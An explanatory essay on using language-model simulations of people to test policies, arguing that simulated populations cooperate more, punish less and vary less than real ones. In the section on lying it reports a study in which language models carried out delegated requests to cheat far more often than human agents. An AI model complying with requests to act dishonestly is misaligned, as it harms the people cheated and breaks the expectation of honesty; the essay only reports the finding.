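# Designing institutions and policies with simulated people who are nicer than real ones

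## What does it mean to test a policy on simulated people?

Testing a policy on simulated people means describing the policy to a computer program that can play many different people, recording what each one does, and adding up the results. The policy may be a tax schedule, a way of assigning children to schools, or the wording of a public health message. Planners in transport, public health and economics have used simulations for decades, mostly with simulated people who followed a few instructions from a programmer. Newer simulations use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the simulated people can read a policy and respond to it in plain English.

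An online platform normally tests a new rule on some of its real users. *PolicySim* (2026) argues for using simulated users instead, because feedback from real trials comes late and the trials may do irreversible harm. Simulated people are also cheap. *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, Andi Qu's entry for an MIT essay prize, cites a simulated survey of more than 2,000 people that cost $29. Some governments and companies already run tests of this kind. But simulated people often cooperate more readily and behave more honestly than real ones, so a rule that works only when people behave well could pass such a test and then fail with real people.

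### How researchers make a simulated person

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after the words "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". The program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats, and can write whole pages this way.

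A model that has learned from text alone is a base model. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more quiz questions, because such questions often appear in lists in books and on websites. Developers then use post-training to make the model helpful, honest, harmless or better at reasoning, and a post-trained model answers "Paris". Post-training may also change the model's behavior in less welcome ways. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with this kind of training could correctly describe a 70-to-30 split between two outcomes, but gave the same outcome in all 200 calls when asked for one at a time. Two hundred simulated people made that way would all give the same answer to that question.

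To play somebody in particular, the model needs a persona prompt, a description of the person it is to answer as. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, opened their prompts with lines ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian" and then asked about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. The left-wing personas always judged the rise unfair, and the right-wing ones minded it less. (In about half of the combinations of politics and price that the researchers tried, all 100 answers were identical.)

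A collection of many such answers is called a silicon sample, a term that Argyle and colleagues introduced. They turned the details of thousands of real participants in American political surveys into short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, continue the text. When asked for four words to describe Democrats, one simulated conservative answered liberal, socialist, communist and atheist.

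A digital twin is a more ambitious kind of simulation, which represents one real person and draws on that person's own data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made 1,052 twins from two-hour interviews in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The participants' side of each interview ran to about 6,500 words, and the researchers put the entire transcript into the prompt whenever they asked the twin a question. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that analysts can combine twins into any group they want to study, but can't break a rougher persona, such as a generic "conservative man of 60", down into individuals.

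Survey respondents of this sort answer alone, but in an interacting simulated population, what one person does changes what the others face. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 residents. Each resident had a persona and a record of past experiences and conversations. The residents started conversations, passed on news and organised group activities with little scripting. Policy tests often need interaction because a rule's effect on one person depends on how everyone else responds to it.

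### Mechanisms and honesty

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions or reports into an outcome. Auctions and income taxes are examples. The designer does not know what participants want or own, so has to rely on what they choose to do or say. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is in each participant's interest.

The standard example is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $50 to Ana. If her strongest rival bids $40, an honest bid of $50 wins her the painting for $40, a gain of $10. A bid of $45 would win at the same price, and a bid of $35 would lose the painting and the $10 gain. If the rival bids $60 instead, an honest bid loses and she pays nothing, while a bid of $65 would win the painting for $60, a loss of $10. Ana's bid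 affects only whether she wins, because her strongest rival's bid sets the price she would pay. So as long as the bidders do not collude, she cannot do better than to bid her true value.

In an ordinary sealed auction, the winner pays their own bid. If Ana values the item at $50 and bids $50, she gains nothing by winning, so she has good reason to bid less. Simulated bidders who always bid honestly would not distort a test of the second-price auction, where honest bidding is in their interest anyway. In a test of the ordinary auction, they would all bid their full values, and the test would overestimate what the seller would earn from real bidders.

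The same problem arises in school choice, which matters to more people. Families rank schools, and a procedure matches children to places. Qu notes that these procedures assume truthful rankings, although many parents rank strategically, sometimes coordinating with other parents and sometimes because they misunderstand the rules. Under the procedure that Boston used until 2005, a family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get in could find its second choice already full, so careful families had reason to rank a safer school first. Qu hopes that simulated parents will show economists how stated preferences come to differ from true ones. They can do this only if they are as ready as real parents to misstate what they want.

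### Four games

Much of the evidence on how nice simulated people are comes from four short games that economists and psychologists use to measure prosocial behaviour. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) defines such behaviour as action that benefits others and usually requires a personal sacrifice.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split and the second can accept or reject it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, but real responders usually reject offers below about 30 percent, so a proposer may make a fair offer just to avoid rejection. That motive can't explain generosity in the dictator game, because the second player can't reject the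 split.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always pays more, since it earns $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. But if both players reason this way, each gets $1 when they could each have had $3.

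The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Four players hold $20 each, and each puts any part of it into a common pot without knowing what the others will give. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whoever gave. A player therefore ends with:

$20 − own gift + half of everybody's gifts together

If all four players give $10, the pot holds $40, doubles to $80 and returns $20 to each, so each ends with $30. If one player gives nothing while the others still give $10, the pot holds $30, doubles to $60 and returns $15 to each. That player ends with $35 and the other three with $25. Players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they give, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if all four are selfish, each ends with the $20 they started with, rather than the $40 each would have if all had given everything.

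A player who takes a share without contributing is a free rider. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if enough others do, and a few free riders can discourage them from contributing. In experiments with repeated rounds and no punishment, contributions typically start fairly high and then decline.

Experimenters usually pay out real money in these games. Thielmann and colleagues explain that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but a player in a paid game has to give up money to look more generous than he is. A language model in the same game gives up nothing, because the $20 is only a phrase in its prompt. Its answer is therefore closer to a questionnaire answer than to a choice in a paid experiment.

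### One design run: the LLM Economist

The games measure behaviour under a fixed rule, but a designer wants to use the simulated people's behaviour to choose the rule. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for income tax, in a simulated economy where language models played up to 100 workers and one planner.

Each simulated worker has a skill level, in effect an hourly wage, which the researchers drew from a distribution that matches American incomes in a 2023 census survey. Each also has a persona, which a language model wrote from population statistics. One is a 32-year-old founder of a small technology company who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who considers taxes a civic duty.

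At every step a worker sees its income before and after tax, its tax rate and some recent history, and returns a single number, its weekly hours, between 0 and 100. The program multiplies hours by skill to get income, deducts the tax, and pays the whole revenue back in equal shares. A worker with a skill of $30 an hour who returns 40 thus earns $1,200 before tax. The program then computes the worker's utility, a score for how well off the worker is:

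utility = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ · l^δ

Here c is income after tax and rebate, and l is hours of work. The constant η makes each extra dollar add less utility than the one before, while ψ and δ set how much work lowers utility. The worker's next prompt includes feedback on its last change, for instance that cutting hours lowered its utility and that it should therefore work more.

The planner acts only once every 128 steps, which make up a "tax year". It sees the spread of incomes and utilities, the scores of recent schedules and the best schedule so far, and may then raise or lower each bracket's rate by up to 20 points. The long year gives the workers time to settle into new hours before the planner judges the result. With years of only 8 steps, the planner reached about 62 percent of the best attainable welfare, compared with 90 percent with 128.

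The planner tries to raise a welfare score, the sum of all workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income before tax. A unit of utility for a worker earning $30,000 thus counts four times as much as one for a worker earning $120,000. In the version with the seven American tax brackets, the planner's final schedule scored 93 percent above the actual federal schedule. A schedule in the style of the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose theory sets lower rates where people's incomes respond more strongly to tax, scored 114 percent above the federal one. In their abstract, Karten and colleagues report gains over Saez's solutions, but the Saez schedules scored higher in both of their direct comparisons, although the search for those schedules started from the planner's own result. All of these scores come from simulated workers.

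The workers can change only their hours, though in one variant they also vote on who should be planner. They cannot take undeclared cash payments, understate their income, invent a deduction or move abroad. The program calculates each worker's income and deducts the tax automatically, so compliance is perfect under every schedule the planner could propose. It would be just as perfect if the workers were dishonest, because the simulation has no tax return to falsify. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop with 50 simulated households over 120 simulated months. Its households choose how much to work and consume, and a formula again collects the tax.

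Goodwill can still affect results in the LLM Economist, though less obviously. In the seven-bracket version, the language model playing each worker also judges whether the tax is acceptable, and the program subtracts a large penalty from the utility of any worker who is dissatisfied. One simulated entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 complained of inefficient government spending but still declared himself satisfied. If the model plays taxpayers who are more forgiving than real ones, heavy taxes will score better than they should, even though nobody in the simulation can cheat.

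### The argument for worrying

The worry about tests of this kind is a short argument with three premises:

1. Simulated people are nicer than the real people who will live under the rule. They give more, free-ride less and tell the truth more often.
2. Some rules work well only if people are nice, and others work nearly as well when they are not.
3. Designers pick the rule that scores best on simulated people.

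It follows that designers will sometimes pick a rule that needs more niceness than real people have.

Suppose the designer of a public goods game has to choose between the voluntary pot and a compulsory levy that takes $10 from each player, doubles the money and shares it out as before, but costs $2 per player to run. The levy leaves everybody with $28, however selfish they are. The voluntary pot leaves the average player with $20 plus the average gift, so it is better only if the average gift is more than $8. Simulated players who all give $10 end with $30, and the designer chooses the voluntary pot. Real players who give $4 on average will end with an average of $24, which is less than the levy would have left them. If real players gave $9, the simulation would still have overestimated their generosity, but the designer would have chosen the better rule, which is why the conclusion needs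 the word "sometimes".

The first premise is empirical, and it may not hold for every model or prompt. When Horton and colleagues gave language models a set of dictator games with no instructions about what to value, some models maximized the total payoff and others tended to be selfish. When the researchers told models to care only about equality, or only about themselves, the models did so. The voters in the LLM Economist were not always nice either. In a run with three workers, two kept voting each other in as planner, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off.

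The second premise is partly a matter of logic. We can prove that a selfish bidder will bid truthfully in a second-price auction and that a selfish player will give nothing in a one-round public goods game. How much a real tax or benefit scheme relies on goodwill is again an empirical question, because it depends on how many people would cheat if they could and how many would be caught.

The third premise is also empirical, but it concerns designers rather than simulated people. The way the tools work gives it some support. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) presents a public web application in which simulated residents answer questions about a policy. The resulting report is used to revise the policy, and the cycle repeats before anything happens in the physical community. PolicySim likewise optimises a platform's rules on simulated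 users before the platform applies them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) repeats an older claim that simulations let governments drop policies that do not give the expected results. Designers could drop a rule that relies on enforcement at that stage, before the behaviour of real people has shown why it was necessary.

Not everyone who runs simulations works this way. Horton and colleagues treat them as pilots for finding out which experiments are worth running, and say that the results still need confirmation from real people. A designer who then tested the best few rules on real people would make the third premise false, or at least much weaker. This is harder to do for a national tax than for a laboratory game. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that nobody can check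 a forecast against events that never took place, so once a government has adopted one rule, it can only guess what the rejected ones would have done.

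## How much nicer are simulated people than real ones?

The argument for worrying starts from a comparison of simulated people with real ones, whom economists have studied for much longer. Experimenters have paid people to play the ultimatum game since the early 1980s, and the other games for almost as long. Real players are somewhat selfish but not entirely so, and they differ widely from one another.

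### What real people do

In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than 100 papers and found that the average player gave away 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent of players gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found about 37 percent of people cooperate in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. In a similar analysis of public goods games, players contributed an average of 38 percent of what they held.

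In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran ten-round games with groups of four in 16 cities. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to a shared pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the data from 96 of these players, in the Swiss city of St. Gallen. Their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens between the first round and the last.

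Much of this decline comes from conditional cooperators. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30 percent gave nothing no matter how much the others gave. Conditional cooperators typically add only 50 to 70 cents for every extra dollar that the others give on average, so contributions can fall over time even in a group with no free riders.

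In another version of the St. Gallen game, players could pay to reduce each other's earnings. Punishing free riders usually keeps contributions up, but Herrmann and colleagues found that while players in some cities punished only low contributors, players in others punished high contributors just as heavily. In a few cities, this was enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment.

To measure lying, researchers often ask participants to roll a die in private and report the number, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports from a large group average 3.5, so a higher average shows how much the group lied. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies and found that people pass up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. If each spot on the die paid $1, they would earn about $4.10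 on average, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone reported a six. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) covered 565 experiments with dice, coins and other tasks. Dishonesty varied with the size of the reward and with people's age and gender, and people were more dishonest in laboratories than in field studies.

### Splitting a sum of money

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions that 88,595 people had received on a platform for classroom experiments. Most of these people were college and high school students, and the group spanned more than 50 countries. Each model played each role 30 times. In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave away exactly half every time. GPT-3.5 varied more, but both models gave more on average than people did. Many people kept everything, which neither model ever did.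 Brookins and DeBacker (2024), in *Playing games with GPT*, also found GPT-3.5 fairer than people in this game.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had eight later models play 100 dictator games each. Average gifts ranged from 28 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study had no human participants, but compared with Engel's figure of 28 percent for people, two models gave about as much and the other six gave clearly more.

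The same DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing when Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested it with different instructions in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted the instructions from an ultimatum game that Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran in villages in northeast India. The wording was meant to draw low offers, and the sums ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, about 1,600 hours' wages. Polachek and colleagues gave the ultimatum game to ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four offered larger shares than the villagers at every sum, two offered smaller shares at every sum, and the other four offered larger shares at some sums and smaller shares at others.

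Five of the ten models gave away more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. People do the reverse, because a dictator's offer can't be rejected. An economist who used one of those five models to study how the threat of rejection affects generosity would wrongly conclude that it makes people less generous. When the sum grew, the villagers offered smaller shares, but only one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, cut its share at every step.

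### Cooperating with a partner

The early models cooperated far more often than people did in the prisoner's dilemma. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, against 37 percent for people in earlier laboratory experiments. Mei and colleagues tested two models in a five-round version, and in the first round the models cooperated 77 and 92 percent of the time, against 45 percent for people.

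The two human figures differ because people adjust to the game, above all to whether they will meet the same partner again. In a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and only 28.5 percent of the time when their partners kept changing. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with five small open models. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 percent with a fixed partner to 88 percent with changing ones. Unlike people, Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 percent) than with a fixed one (28 percent). With changing partners, all five models cooperated more than people did.

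This is weak evidence by itself. Gao and Raffo, who work at a high school, ran each model once per version, and the models were already old by 2026. But *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, from 2024, supports the same conclusion. It compares groups in which anyone can meet anyone with networks in which players keep the same few neighbours. The models cooperated more in the mixed groups, whereas people cooperate more in the networks.

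A larger experiment gave a different result. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a human experiment that had more than 1,200 players, with language models in place of the people. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In each round, every player chose green (cooperate) or brown (defect), and that choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and all other choices earned nothing. In a control version, the experimenters reshuffled the links between players every round.

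The researchers first tried nine open models on the grid. Cooperation rates differed markedly between them. Qwen3 cooperated the most, while Meta's Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and they used it for the full comparison. The table gives the average rate of cooperation and, in brackets, the standard deviation, which measures how far individual players typically lie from the average.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
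|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed links | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular, fixed links | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, reshuffled links | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular, reshuffled links | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

In three of the four versions, the simulated players cooperated less than the real ones. Over-cooperation is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and someone with human data for comparison may be able to find a model without it. But Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues picked Llama 4 because it was close to the human data, so we can't infer that open models in general are about as cooperative as people.

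The range is wider among commercial models. Affonso ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, including several models from early 2026 such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent, and GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, cooperated 1.5 percent. The human average of 37 percent falls near the middle of this range, but the comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one-round games. The models played ten rounds, and repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate for a while. The frontier models also played only programmed opponents, with one trial per pairing, while the smaller models played each other as well.

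The last round allows a better comparison, because human data exist for repeated games and nobody can retaliate once the game is over. People cooperate in about 10 to 20 percent of last rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and then never in the tenth. A population simulated with Gemini 3 Pro would therefore look quite generous for most of the game but end up more selfish than a real one.

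A designer also can't assume that a new version of a model will be as nice as the old one. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 percent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.

### Free riders that reason

Several reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, are the clearest exceptions to the premise that simulated people are nicer than real ones. Li and Shirado compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of four models in one-round games. In their public goods game, the model could contribute all of its money or none, and the experimenters doubled the pot.

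| Model | Average gift as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
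| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, though Claude barely changed and DeepSeek-V3 was already defecting without it. Surprisingly, OpenAI's o1 contributed to the public good only a fifth of the time but gave away 42 percent in the dictator game, well above the human average. Tests on o1 would therefore probably lead a charity to overestimate people's generosity and a tax office to underestimate their cooperation.

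Li and Shirado also produced the effect in GPT-4o by making it reason. When they had it break the decision into 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 percent. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut the rate by more than half. They compare this with a human experiment in which people who decided faster cooperated more, although psychologists still dispute what that experiment showed.

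They then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time and earned 740. In groups with two of each, the contribution rate started at about 58 percent and ended below 50 percent, as GPT-4o gave less and o1 gave somewhat more. Only the mixed groups showed a gradual decline resembling that of human groups.

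In a longer game, the real people gave more than almost every model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a public goods experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Before each round, every player chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Rewarding or punishing somebody cost one token. A reward gave the recipient one token, and a punishment took away three.

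Real people contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 was the only model to give more, at 18.7. GPT-4o gave 13.7, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave 5.4 and contributed a quarter or less of its tokens 69 percent of the time. But the average contribution from OpenAI's o3-mini rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 12.6 at the highest, where its contributions also varied much more.

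The people in that experiment punished each other about 1.7 times as often as they rewarded each other. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished anybody. A simulated population can be less generous than a real one and still be too gentle with free riders. Anyone testing whether a community could police its own rules would need to know about both differences.

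Teo tested whether simulated players reproduce the decline that Herrmann and colleagues saw in St. Gallen. He used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in 360 combinations of size, wording and other settings. On average, contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, and no combination matched the human fall of 0.91. When Teo asked the largest model what it would give if the others averaged a certain amount, its answers rose with that amount about as steeply as a human conditional cooperator's do, but it did not act that way as the rounds went by. Teo tested only one family of models, but the error matters for policy because a voluntary scheme that real people would abandon within ten rounds could look stable indefinitely in a simulation.

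Some models also play closer to theory than people do in games where kindness hardly matters. In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players are perfectly rational and know that the others are too, they all pick 0. People average about 37, while leading models averaged about 18 in an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) that Teo describes.

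Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, explains such results by proposing that models retrieve the textbook solution to a well-known game, whereas people, who cannot do the full calculation, depart from it in systematic ways. This would fit DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed to Li and Shirado's public good, but not GPT-4o, which contributed 96 percent of the time even though the textbook answer was never to contribute. The proposal also has trouble explaining the finding of Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, that models do well in self-interested games such as the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games where two players have to coordinate their choices, since textbooks cover those games too.

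### How the wording changes the answer

A researcher can also make the same model more or less generous by changing the prompt. Horton and colleagues could do it openly, by telling a model to care only about its own payoff, but changes that look harmless can matter too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) covers 12,000 pairs of simulated players and five languages. Multiplying all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number leaves the strategic problem as it was, but it changed how often the models cooperated, and the size of the change depended on the model and the language. (Real people are not perfectly consistent here either, as the Indian villagers showed when the sums grew.)

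Polachek and colleagues tried to make the models' offers more realistic by adding one sentence to the ultimatum game that asked them to behave like humans. Seven of the ten models then made larger offers. Most of those seven had already been offering more than the villagers, so the added sentence moved their offers further from the villagers'. The models may have been reproducing what people say about fairness, which is common in their training text, rather than what people do with money.

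Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told some of their simulated players that they were students, or gave them a gender, or both, and cooperation stayed about the same. Mei and colleagues, however, found that their models became significantly more generous when they had to explain their choices or when the prompt mentioned an observer. In many policy simulations, researchers ask each simulated person to give reasons because the reasons are interesting to read. This may unintentionally make the simulated people more generous.

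### Do simulated people lie less?

Another part of the first premise of the argument for worrying is that simulated people tell the truth more often than real ones. Results on giving don't show whether this is true, because a person may give generously to a stranger and still understate his income. The player who divides the money in a dictator game has nothing to lie about, and neither does a player deciding how much to put in a common pot. Players exchange information in two of Affonso's 38 games, but he scored those two for risk-taking, not lying.

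Affonso cites one direct comparison, by Köbis and colleagues, who studied what happens when people delegate a task and ask for it to be done dishonestly. Language models complied with such requests 79 to 98 percent of the time, and human agents 42 percent of the time. These rates measure obedience, so they don't show that models are less honest than people when no one asks them to cheat. A model that cheats on request might never do so when it plays an ordinary taxpayer, and a policy simulation depends on what the simulated taxpayer does without being told.

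The die-roll task comes closer to measuring what a designer needs to know, but it is hard to give to a language model, which has no die. If the experimenter puts the number in the prompt, the roll is no longer private. If the experimenter asks the model to imagine a roll, the answers might not average 3.5 even if the payoff has no effect on them. Some models also fail to choose at random, like the one that gave the same outcome in all 200 calls, so a long run of sixes would not prove dishonesty.

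Researchers could get around this by asking the model for imagined rolls twice, once with money attached to high numbers and once without, and checking whether the reported numbers rise. They could also have the model draw a number from a random-number program, with no sign that anyone is watching, and compare its reports with the program's log. Either test would need human participants under the same instructions. Until researchers have run such tests on the models that play simulated citizens, there is much less evidence for the claim about truth-telling than for the claim about generosity.

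### The same person many times over

A model that got the average exactly right could still misrepresent a population by making everybody too similar. In the public goods game, four players start with $20 each. If all four give $10, they end with $30 each. If two give everything and two give nothing, the average gift is still $10, but the givers end with $20 each and the free riders with $40. A fine for free riders would raise no money in the first group and plenty in the second. The second group would also be much less likely to keep giving, since the two givers can see that they are being exploited.

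Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found this error in all four versions of their experiment. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation between simulated players was 6.9 points, against 17 for real ones, and on the reshuffled grid it was 4.7 against 20.9. They also compared the simulated players with identical coin-flippers, each of whom cooperated at random with the average human probability. On the irregular network with fixed links, the coin-flippers reproduced the differences between people better than the simulated players did. When each population was ranked from least to most cooperative, the coin-flippers differed from real players of equal rank by 7.4 points on average, and the simulated players by 9.1.

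Varying the randomness of the model's word choices did not fix this. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with players who flipped a coin usually brought the spread closer to the human one, perhaps because some real participants had also played at random. But the remaining players still did not react to their neighbours as people do. On the fixed grid, simulated players who had just defected responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from real people.

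A test that scores one answer at a time can miss the problem entirely. Mei and colleagues drew one choice by a model and one by a random person, and asked which was more common among people. GPT-4 did better than a random person on average, so it passed their version of the Turing test. But they point out that a model that always made the most common human choice could never lose this contest. A population simulated with that model would include nobody who made a less common choice.

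They also caution against reading too much into the narrow spread of each model's answers. The human data come from thousands of people, while 30 answers from GPT-4 are more like 30 answers from one person, and one person might answer just as consistently. This is a fair defence of GPT-4 as an individual, but it doesn't help a designer who uses GPT-4 to play everyone in a town.

Mixing models or settings restores some of the missing spread. In Teo's beauty contest, each version of Qwen put nearly all of its guesses on one or two numbers, and a measure of relative spread was 0.109, compared with 0.200 for people. Pooling different versions raised it to 0.179. But a simulation also needs the right people at each end of the spread. A simulation of a divided country, for instance, has to get the differences between its political parties right.

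Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, using dictator games in which players knew the other person's party. In one American experiment, real Democrats gave fellow Democrats $0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and real Republicans favoured their own side by $0.65. A Qwen base model given only a list of each person's survey answers produced gaps of $1.66 for Democrats and $0.26 for Republicans. When given a long life story for each person, it produced gaps of $0.72 and $0.73. Across the games, life stories gave the most consistent match to the human results, though not the closest match in every comparison.

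Moon and colleagues used base models because they think post-training weakens or eliminates negative traits, and so disproportionately removes simulated people who have them. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average.

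## Why do language models make people nicer?

Moon and colleagues blame post-training for the shortage of unpleasant simulated people. Other researchers point to the text that models learn from, the textbook games they may have memorized, or the way a simulation is built. The cause matters because different causes need different fixes. Using a base model might fix a problem that post-training created, but it would not help if the simulation gave the simulated people no chance to misbehave. Any explanation also has to account for the models that cooperate less than people do.

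### Post-training

Developers often post-train a model in two steps. They show it examples of good answers, and then they score the answers it gives and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, set out where the scoring step leads in theory:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

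Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model would cooperate in 40 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, and cooperation scores 2β higher than defection. The odds of cooperating rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the post-trained model cooperates 83 percent of the time. The simulated players also become more alike, because the share of defectors shrinks from 60 percent to 17 percent. If defection, the textbook answer, scored 2β higher instead, cooperation would fall to about 8 percent.

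*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of base and post-trained models. The researchers compiled Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed one key for a real English word, such as "seaplane", and another for an invented one, such as "bunkpunk". The researchers gave each model the transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to the participant's response. The model's penalty was the negative logarithm of that probability, so it was 0.11 for a response assigned 90 percent and 2.30 for one assigned 10 percent.

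Post-trained models were worse at predicting people than their base models in almost every comparison. The average loss was d = 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, and d = 0.14 for reasoning models. (The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small.) The gap for instruction-tuned models grew with each generation of the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. If post-training only made models overconfident in the right answers, they would still pick the most common human response as often as before, but they picked it less often.

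These figures measure how well models fit human behaviour in general, not niceness. A model that simulated everybody as selfish would lose points, as would one that simulated everybody as generous, and some tasks, such as the one with "bunkpunk", don't involve kindness or selfishness at all. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports an average loss of 0.18 in psycholinguistics experiments and 0.06 in economic games, the smallest for any type of experiment.

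Shapira and colleagues had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated two-player games. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human decisions in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games the result reversed, and the post-trained model's predictions correlated better in 57 of 71 comparisons. Within bargaining games too, post-trained models usually predicted decisions better in the first round but almost always worse after that.

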